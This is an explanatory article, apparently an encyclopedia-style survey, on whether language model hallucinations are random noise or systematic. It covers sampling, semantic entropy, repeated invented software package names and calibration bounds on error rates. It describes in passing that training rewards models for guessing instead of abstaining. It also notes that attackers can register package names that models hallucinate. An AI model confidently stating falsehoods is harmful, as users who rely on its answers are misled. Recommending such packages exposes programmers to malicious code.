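# Whether language model hallucinations are random errors or systematic results of training for fluent text

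## What it means to call a false answer random or systematic

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look up facts, summarise documents and write code. A chatbot may give the wrong date of birth for a real person, or cite a book that does not exist, in the same fluent prose it uses for correct answers. Researchers call a plausible statement by a language model a hallucination if it is false or its sources do not support it.

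The word "hallucination" comes from medicine, where it means a perception without a stimulus. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, explains that in a language model it means only that the program has produced nonfactual content in response to a question, often with no sign that the content is made up. Cossio also describes a common division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text the user supplied, as when a summary reverses an article's claim. Extrinsic ones conflict with the training data or the outside world.

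Some people think hallucinations are noise from the chance involved in generating text, while others think they result regularly from how developers train and score the models. If an error is noise around a correct answer, asking several times and taking the most frequent reply should remove it. If it has a stable cause, repetition will mostly reproduce it, and someone has to change the training or keep the model away from certain questions.

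### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over the steps:

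$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Chance enters when the software picks. Sampling means drawing the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much chance enters, by dividing each score $z_i$ before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives three dates probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 66, 24 and 11 per cent. At zero, the software always picks the top date, so the answer can be consistent even though the model gave it only a 50 per cent probability. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) lists two further settings that developers use: top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

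The model first learns its probabilities in pretraining, from the distribution of a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training texts, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. A common false sentence counts in this average just as a common true one does. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues, human preferences between answers, or rewards. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual purpose of training on human preferences as making output coherent, human-like and persuasive, aims that do not include making it true.

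Fluency is different from correctness. Fluency is how well a text fits the patterns of ordinary writing, and researchers often measure it by the probability a model gives to the text. Correctness is whether a statement is true or meets the standard set by its task. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that an output can be false even when $P(y \mid x)$, the model's probability for output $y$ given input $x$, is high.

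Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and the share that are right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a well-calibrated model can still be wrong very often, provided its confidence is low where it is often wrong. A model can also respond to uncertainty by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know".

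Whether a sentence is correct also depends on its purpose. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for an activity that involves words and has its own standards for using them properly. His examples, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, include reporting an event and making up a story. A witness who tells the police that a car was red is wrong if it was blue. A novelist can call a car red whatever the colour of any real car, but she makes a mistake if the same car turns blue two pages later without a reason. A sentence that is a hallucination in a report can therefore be good fiction. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) bases its account of hallucination on Wittgenstein's idea that such standards belong to shared practices.

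### Four questions inside the word "random"

In ordinary speech "random" covers several properties that need not go together. Four questions pull them apart, and each calls for a different test.

In the strict sense, a random error is one that changes by chance when the same question is asked again. False answers that vary this way are called confabulations, a narrower term than hallucinations. Repeating the prompt word for word is an easy test, but the result depends partly on the temperature setting. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives an example where the correct answer was 1992. Google's Gemini answered 1870 every time at temperature zero, and 1875, give or take five years, at temperature 1. Removing chance from the sampling eliminated the variation but left an error of more than a century.

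Does the answer change when somebody rewords the prompt? A model can be steady under exact repetition and still shift when "What is the probability that" becomes "How likely is it that". *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability judgments fit together as the laws of probability require, shows how to separate the two possibilities. The researchers put some items in three wordings and write each measured inconsistency as

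$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the inconsistency that item $i$ shows under every wording and $e_{ik}$ is the part that comes and goes with wording $k$. If $\mu_i$ is near zero, the model is merely unstable. If it stays away from zero, the judgments really do conflict and no choice of words will repair them. The same split works for false answers generally, although few people who call a hallucination random say which part they mean.

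A model's errors are systematic in one good sense of the word if a researcher can predict which questions it will get wrong, even if nobody can guess what the false answers will be. To test this, she needs many questions and some property of them that she can measure beforehand, such as how often a fact appears in the training text. She then checks whether that property separates the questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

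False answers can be systematic in the sense that they lean in a particular direction. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilos has this kind of error, and its owner can correct for it. False answers may likewise cluster at one value or on one side of the truth. Checking for this requires a collection of wrong answers and some idea of how they would be distributed without a lean.

An error is systematic if a stable cause makes it possible to predict either when the error will occur or what it will be. By this definition, an error can be both systematic and random if we can predict that a question will produce a false answer, but the answer varies randomly when the question is repeated.

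### A birthday and a letter count

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with such a case. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

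The model gave a different wrong date on each of three tries, but it was predictable that a guess would be wrong. Only one of 365 dates is right, so a model that lacks the fact and answers anyway will be wrong about 99.7 per cent of the time if it is equally likely to pick any date. Three tries are too few to show whether its dates favour some part of the year. The behaviour that needs explaining is why the model answered at all when it was explicitly invited not to.

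The other prompt asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1, but in ten independent trials DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3, so its answers varied only slightly and were always too high. This is partly because zero is the only wrong count below 1. But that can't fully explain the errors, because a model whose counts scattered evenly around the right answer would sometimes have answered 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7, so the range was wider across systems than within DeepSeek-V3.

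This failure also has a plausible stable cause. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spells out the word and reliably gets 1. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that DeepSeek-V3 is a poor model for this task. One could therefore have expected, before seeing any of the ten answers, that it would have trouble counting letters. Both trials date from May 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the trials illustrate two kinds of error but don't show how accurate current models are.

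A measure from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, puts rough numbers on the contrast. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the errors are entirely systematic, to 1, when they are entirely random.

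One of the scoring rules they tried, the Brier score, suits both examples. It treats every possible answer as a separate axis and scores an answer by its squared distance from the right one, so each wrong answer scores 2 points. For the letter count, variance then accounts for at most half a point, however the ten answers split between 2 and 3, so the error-incoherence is at most 0.25. For the birthday, a model drawing evenly from the 364 wrong dates would have an error-incoherence just under 0.5. (These are rough calculations that neither paper makes.) Even when the wrong dates are completely scattered, about half the error is bias, because their average gives no weight to the right date. Asking repeatedly and taking a vote would not correct the answer in either example.

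Another example from Kalai and colleagues falls somewhere between the two. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed in 2001. ChatGPT got the university right but gave a wrong title and the year 2002. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama, Meta's model, at MIT in 2007, each with a different title. No two answers agree, but the details all stay within a narrow range of plausible ones. Every title would suit a thesis on machine learning or algorithms, and every university is a famous American one.

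### The two views in print

The noise view has an everyday form and a measured one. The everyday form appears in encyclopedia wording that says chatbots may embed "plausible-sounding random falsehoods" in what they write. It fits what users see, since the same chatbot can be right about one obscure person and wrong about the next, or answer wrongly one day and correctly the next. Sampling also provides a mechanism, because it draws tokens by chance, and Kalai and colleagues mention this randomness among the causes proposed in earlier surveys of hallucination.

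Hägele and colleagues supply the strongest recent measurements on this side, though they studied model errors in general rather than hallucinations specifically. They took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length of reasoning, variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, at about the same accuracy, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers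 describe as noisy.

This work gives the noise view only limited support, for two reasons. First, on the multiple-choice sets, each sample used a different random seed and a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance mixes the effect of repeating a question with the effect of changing the examples. Second, the main finding is itself a regularity. If the length of reasoning predicts how scattered the errors will be, then the scatter has a measurable cause.

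On the systematic view, false answers are an expected result of how a model is made. *Irresponsible Counselors* says hallucination "is not a random glitch" but a direct consequence of the training objective and the sampling procedure. Proponents of both views agree that chance is involved but disagree about what it explains. *Beyond Accuracy* calls hallucination an inherent feature of an architecture that works with statistical correlations. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* defines its terms accordingly, using "mistake" for errors that may come from random variation and "hallucination" for those that reflect deeper problems of factual grounding.

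Kalai and colleagues state the view most precisely. They argue that pretraining produces errors on certain kinds of fact at a rate with a calculable lower bound, and that later scoring rewards guessing over declining to answer. Neither claim requires the wrong answers to be the same each time, so the birthday example would support their argument whichever three wrong dates the model had given.

Calling errors systematic is a different claim from calling them inevitable. Cossio reports a proof that for any computable language model, there is some computable set of right answers that the model will fail to match on infinitely many inputs. The proof guarantees failures but doesn't show which questions they occur on, so it can't help someone decide which ones to distrust. Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program that used a fixed database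 of questions and answers and a calculator, and wrote "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Much of the disagreement is about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. It does in the proof, which allows only one correct output per input, but Kalai and colleagues treat it as a valid response.

Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, classify hallucinations as neither random nor systematic. They write for teams that build software to extract facts from medical records, and they define the two types of error by what a developer can do about them. Systematic errors share a cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary, so one repair fixes many of them. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings, have no single root cause and limit the accuracy a system can reach in practice. They place hallucinations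 in "a third category that fits neither type" because, they say, the model generates them independently of what the source text contains.

This makes sense as advice to auditors, because nothing in the record would lead a reviewer to a fluent invention about a patient, so the reviewer has to look for inventions deliberately. It is less convincing as a classification, because an error that does not depend on the source document may still depend on the training data, the wording of the prompt or the type of question. Patterson and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they tell developers to test whether error patterns correlate with prompt wording, input length or type of concept. If such a correlation holds on new documents, the hallucinations occur systematically, even if no single repair removes them.

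## Whether the same false answer comes back when the question is repeated

Researchers have tested whether false answers persist by repeating prompts exactly, rewording them, and removing the randomness from the model's choice of words. Some false answers change from one try to the next, while others come back nearly every time. The proportions depend on the subject, the model and what the researchers change between tries.

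### False answers that scatter

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, make the best case for randomness. One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes wrote that and sometimes wrote KRAS G12D, a different mutant. The answer depended on details as irrelevant as the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of chance draws. Farquhar and colleagues use a measure called semantic entropy to find the questions that produce such confabulations. (Three of the paper's four authors had published a first version of the measure in 2023.)

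The researchers first draw ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. They also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which stays close to the model's top choice, and mark that one right or wrong.

Next they group the ten answers by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Two answers go in the same group if, in the context of the question, neither could be true without the other. They use another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge this, and Farquhar and colleagues found that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

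The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread. If $n_i$ of the $M$ answers fall into group $i$, then

$$SE = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M} \ln \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. When all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$ the entropy is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33 nats. When the answers split five and five, each group contributes about 0.35, for a total of 0.69 nats. When all ten differ, each forms its own group with a share of 0.1, and the entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. This version uses only the text of the answers. A second version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gave to the answers, and it performs about equally well.

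Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics. They used six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now several generations old. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For ordinary entropy, which treats every different wording as a different answer, the figure was 69 per cent. Semantic entropy also did well on 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 little-known people, although the researchers first had to break each biography into single claims and write questions that those claims would answer.

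From these results they conclude that confabulations are a principal category of error. They rely partly on a comparison with a trained classifier, a program that uses the model's internal state and could in principle learn to detect any kind of error, including consistent ones. The classifier also scored 69 per cent, lower than the method that can detect only scatter. This is suggestive, but the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset, which may explain its lower score. The test conditions also made scatter more likely. Where a dataset came with passages that contain the answers, the researchers withheld them, partly to induce confabulations. The grouping also sometimes registers scatter where there is none. For a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" into different groups and flagged a correct answer.

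This method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Suppose a model learned a common misconception from its training text and states it in ten out of ten answers. All ten fall into one group and the entropy is zero, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers. The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so it cannot show whether the answer they agree on is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and their definition of confabulation excludes errors learned from false training data, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

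The method's success also means that chance alone does not decide which questions lead to confabulations. If it did, high entropy over ten samples would not predict a wrong answer.

### Invented software packages that come back

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Invented package names are useful for testing whether a false answer repeats, because anyone can look up a name and it is easy to tell whether two answers give the same one. They are also dangerous, because an attacker who finds out which names a model tends to invent can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for a programmer to follow the model's advice.

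Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 19.7 per cent of the recommended packages did not exist. To see whether the made-up names were random, they sampled 500 prompts that had produced one, ran each prompt ten times and counted how often the same name came back. It came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases, one to nine times in 18 per cent, and never in 39 per cent.

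A single fixed probability cannot produce this pattern. If every invented name had a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each run, about one in a thousand would appear in all ten. Even with a 90 per cent chance, only about a third would, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Many of the names that always returned must therefore be almost certain to appear once the prompt is fixed, and many of those that never returned look more like accidents.

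Spracklen and colleagues conclude that most of these hallucinations are repeatable, because 58 per cent of the names came back more than once in ten attempts. Two appearances is a weak standard for repeatability, but roughly three-quarters of the names that met it came back every time.

The researchers counted only whether the original name came back, so a run without it may have recommended a real package, no package or a different invented one. The 39 per cent is therefore the share of names that did not come back, and the share of errors that went away could be smaller.

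The 43 per cent may be too high because some correct names may have been counted as invented. Spracklen and colleagues treated a name as invented if it was missing from a list of registered packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the main experiment on newer models and at first used a similar test, then found that some of the names it flagged were correct code. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the package's name in the registry. Removing such cases and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A model probably repeats correct names reliably, so names wrongly counted as invented would be more common among those that came back every time. Spracklen and colleagues knew about this difference in names and mostly asked the models to list the packages needed, which should have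 limited the problem, but it is unclear by how much.

Churilov's five models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so it is unclear whether newer systems still repeat some invented names persistently and others only fleetingly. Some inventions do recur across models. All five produced the same 104 names, and *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 11 of its 270 coding prompts fooled all 17 models tested.

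### Errors that survive rewording

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) test whether errors persist when the form of the prompt changes. In one example, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made the same mistake on a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, so an ordinary test would have recorded their mistakes as identical. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, one version switched between answers. The other, which had been further trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

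Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different forms of a prompt lead to different answers on individual questions. They measure it over a whole test with a quantity called ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two forms of the prompt produce different choices. For a single question they use self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen forms of the prompt produce the same choice:

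$$SC_x = 1 - \Pr\left[G(p^i(x)) \neq G(p^j(x))\right]$$

Here $G(p^i(x))$ is the model's choice when question $x$ appears in the form $p^i$. They count an answer as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 forms of the prompt, a split of 18 to 2 just passes and a split of 17 to 3 fails. They call a stable wrong answer a "prompt-agnostic error" and any unstable answer randomness, even if the answer to the standard prompt was right.

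The test covered 16 models and eight sets of questions, and the results differed sharply by subject. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch popular misconceptions, rearranging the worked examples in the prompt changed the choice of the largest model in each family on only 17 to 23 per cent of questions, and most of the errors were stable. One Llama model consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the American civil rights movement, though Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, shuffling the options changed the choice on between 31 and 61 per cent of questions, and many of the unstable answers were numbers.

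A model's overall accuracy does not show how often its answers change when the options are reordered. Reordering barely changed Llama 2 13B Chat's score of about 35 per cent on Med-HALT, but it changed the model's choice on 61 per cent of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on 31 per cent.

In these figures, "randomness" means that the model's answer changed when the form of the prompt changed. The researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability instead of sampling answers, so repeating a prompt exactly would have produced the same choice. This sensitivity to the prompt's form may have causes of its own, such as a preference for options in a certain position, so the figures may support the noise view in medicine less strongly than they seem to.

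The comparison between subjects is also imperfect because the researchers changed different things in different tests. Shuffling the options in a medical question may disturb a model more than rearranging worked examples does. But they tried 50 arrangements on TruthfulQA and only 20 on Med-HALT. More arrangements give an answer more chances to change, so the stability of the misconceptions is, if anything, more impressive. The tests were all multiple-choice and used only older open models.

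Ganesh and colleagues also tested what common hallucination detectors pick up. They computed four scores, each based on the model's probabilities, its internal representations or its judgment of its own answer. They then compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and of stable and unstable ones. Across three question sets, the averages differed significantly (at the 5 per cent level) between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons. They differed between right and wrong answers in only 6 of 12, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that the detectors pick up "consistency, not correctness". That is a little too strong for Med-HALT, where three of the four scores did differ between right and wrong answers. The pattern makes sense if instability is a useful warning sign only in subjects where most errors are unstable.

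Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for the errors that such detectors are most likely to miss, which are false answers to which the model gives a high probability. They collected trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly in all six tries, five of which used some randomness in sampling. Then they put the same questions in a short scene. In one version, someone with a childlike tone asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test, and Bob answers. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

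Simhi and colleagues used three measures to decide which wrong answers counted as certain: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the hallucinations still counted as certain. The problem was worse in instruction-trained models. About 20 per cent of hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of the Mistral model, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

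Any threshold for certainty could leave some errors on the wrong side by accident, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors in both scenes. They divided the number of questions that did so in both by the number that did so in at least one. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, this overlap was between 18 and 36 per cent, depending on the model and the question set. Random samples of the same number of hallucinations overlapped by only 3 to 13 per cent. For Llama on trivia, the figures were 27 and 4 per cent.

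This rules out pure noise, but it is weaker evidence of persistence than the package experiment. Most of the high-certainty errors in one scene were not high-certainty errors in the other, and the overlap only counts questions, so it doesn't show whether the false answer was the same both times. By design, none of these errors occur when the question is asked without the scene. The Alice and Bob prompt also describes Alice as the smarter of the two and includes the advice that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a model that gives Bob a wrong answer may be writing him as a plausible weak student. The school-project version doesn't have this flaw, and it also produced high-certainty errors.

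Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of these errors, and checking how much repeated samples differ worked worst. In the published version, Simhi and colleagues added a better-performing method that uses signals inside the model.

### Taking chance out of the choice of words

A developer can remove the randomness from sampling by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This improves accuracy only when the model ranks the right answer first. In the earlier example, the model gives three dates probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Greedy decoding raises its accuracy on that question from 50 to 100 per cent if the first date is right, but lowers it from 30 per cent to zero if the second is right.

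*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, averaged over eight models, 24.7 per cent of Python package names were invented under default sampling and 19.3 per cent under greedy decoding. Removing chance therefore cut the rate by a little over a fifth. The greedy figure did not vary between runs. Retrieval, which adds looked-up information to the prompt, brought the rate down to 11.5 per cent. At least two of the eight models are tiny by current standards, with fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the effect of removing chance could be different in large ones.

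Spracklen and colleagues tested models across the full range of temperatures. The rate at which OpenAI's models invented packages rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2. At 2, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8 per cent of its packages and GPT-4 8.9 per cent. Some open models allow temperatures up to 5, and near the top of that range they produced more invented packages than real ones. The randomness added by a high temperature can clearly cause hallucinations, but most systems run between 0.7 and 1, where temperature had little effect on the OpenAI models' error rate.

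They also tried cutting off improbable tokens, for instance by sampling only from the five most probable ones. If invented names came from chance draws of improbable tokens, this should have made them less frequent. Instead, their rate rose slightly, by 1.16 per cent on average across ten such settings. This is in some tension with the later experiment, where greedy decoding helped, because greedy decoding also excludes improbable tokens. But the models and prompts differed, and both effects were small compared with the errors that remained.

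Other experiments support this. All the hallucinations that Simhi and colleagues studied came from greedy decoding, and Ganesh and colleagues found thousands of wrong choices without sampling.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so a false answer can repeat even if it was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Repetition is stronger evidence of a systematic error when the answers are randomly sampled, as they were when Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers.

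### Bias, variance and majority voting

Another common remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. Splitting the error into bias and variance shows how much this can help. The table does so, again with the Brier score, for a question with four options where A is correct. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

| The model's choices over many tries | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Winner of a large vote |
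|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | B (wrong) |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | B, C or D (wrong) |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 | B (wrong) |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | A (right) |

The last two rows have the same variance but opposite results. In both cases, voting removes the variation and settles on the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, voting makes the error more consistent. When the model chooses between two answers and has a 60 per cent chance of giving the right one on each try, a vote over 11 tries is right about 75 per cent of the time and a vote over 101 tries about 98 per cent. When the chance is 40 per cent, the same votes are right about 25 and 2 per cent of the time.

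With this score, variance makes up at least half of the error whenever the right answer is the most frequent one. So if variance makes up less than half of the error on a question, voting can't correct the answer. Voting can also fail when variance makes up most of the error, because one wrong answer can still be more frequent than the right one.

This gives a practical reason to care about the conditions under which Hägele and colleagues found variance dominating. These were longer chains of reasoning and action, and an artificial setting in which variance came to dominate as models grew. They mainly ask whether future AI failures will look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like industrial accidents, and many of their tasks provide little evidence about hallucination. A program that fails its tests or a bad choice in a safety scenario is not a false statement about the world,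 and the artificial setting does not test factual recall.

Their multiple-choice questions have factual answers, and the general-knowledge ones come closest to the subject. The science questions often need several steps of reasoning, so a wrong choice may come from a slip along the way, which one would expect to vary between tries. A list of options also prevents a model from making up a date or a book title. The findings give some reason to expect voting to help with long calculations and hard reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence about questions that ask for a single fact.

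Sampling several answers to such questions and taking the most common one is likely to help only if the right answer is among the model's likely ones. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures how often this is so for Qwen and Llama models of many sizes, adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In the instruction-trained versions, the right answer had substantial probability in 16 to 47 per cent of hallucinations, and this share rose with model size. More samples could help in these cases, although a wrong answer may still be more probable. In the other 53 to 84 per cent, the right answer was too improbable to come out as the most common except by luck.

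Voting can do better than greedy decoding on longer answers, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. For example, a right answer might have a 60 per cent probability but begin with either of two words, at 30 per cent each, while every wrong answer begins with the same third word, at 40 per cent. Greedy decoding would pick the third word and produce a wrong answer. A vote that groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would usually find the right one.

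When the wrong answers vary widely, a vote may have no clear winner, and the system can then decline to answer. Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to decide when to decline, and find that accuracy improves on the remaining questions. Declining avoids giving a false birthday, for example, but doesn't supply the true one. If the model invents the same package name ten times out of ten, voting can't expose the error, so a programmer has to check the name against an outside source. The obvious check is whether the name exists in the package registry, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that this fails if an attacker has already registered it.

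## Why rare facts produce errors at a predictable rate

Kalai and colleagues propose predicting errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, by counting how many of these facts appear only once in the training text. They argue that this count sets a minimum error rate for a base model, which has gone through pretraining but not post-training. Researchers can also repeat a prompt to check whether a false answer is stable, but they can't use this method to predict which questions will produce false answers.

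### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. If nothing in the training data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, no program can reliably judge birthdays for people it has no data on. They prove that a well-calibrated base model will then also write false birthdays.

They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$, which contain $|V|$ and $|E|$ texts. They assume that the training text follows a distribution $p$ and contains no errors. Real training text does contain some, which they expect to raise the error rate. As before, $\hat{p}(x)$ is the model's probability for text $x$. The chance that a text the model writes is an error is $\text{err}$, the total probability the model gives to texts in $E$.

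They call the judging task Is-It-Valid, or IIV. Half of its items are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random with equal chances. The base model can do this task too, through a simple rule: accept a text if the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$, and reject it otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. In its simplest version, without prompts, the main result is

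$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of texts above the threshold and the share of the training text made up of those same texts.

The bound follows from the two mistakes the rule can make. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the rule accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, twice that share. Accepted errors therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test.

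The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose valid texts below the threshold make up 30 per cent of the training text, and so 15 per cent of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, texts below the threshold must also make up 30 per cent of the model's output. Little of that 30 per cent can be valid, because there are at most $|V|$ valid texts and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest is errors. Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives the bound.

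A single unknown birthday shows how close the bound can come to the true error rate. Suppose a model has no information about the date and gives each of the 365 days the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date's probability of 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. Since no date is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

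If the model always gives the same wrong date, it is wrong every time, but $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls to zero. The bound is therefore informative only for roughly calibrated models, and an overconfident model can have an error rate far above it.

Kalai and colleagues give a good reason to expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If texts above the threshold make up 70 per cent of the training text but only 60 per cent of the model's output, raising their probabilities by a small common factor would lower the training loss. They show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, so training that reaches a minimum should bring $\delta$ close to zero. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Those measurements come from multiple-choice questions, so they are indirect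 evidence about free text.

Missing information is only one reason the rule can fail. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from just the two words before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

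### Facts that appear only once

The error rate for birthdays depends on how often a question is about someone whose birthday was not in the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such quantities, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next item will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. This works because an item removed at random from the collection is missing from the rest only if it appeared once, so the chance that it would have been new is exactly the share of such items.

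Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, were the first to connect this estimate to hallucination. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule can tell a reader whether such a post is true, and most posts like it would be false if somebody made them up at random. Their version left out prompts and answers like "I don't know". The 2025 version includes both:

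$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. The bound holds with probability at least 99 per cent.

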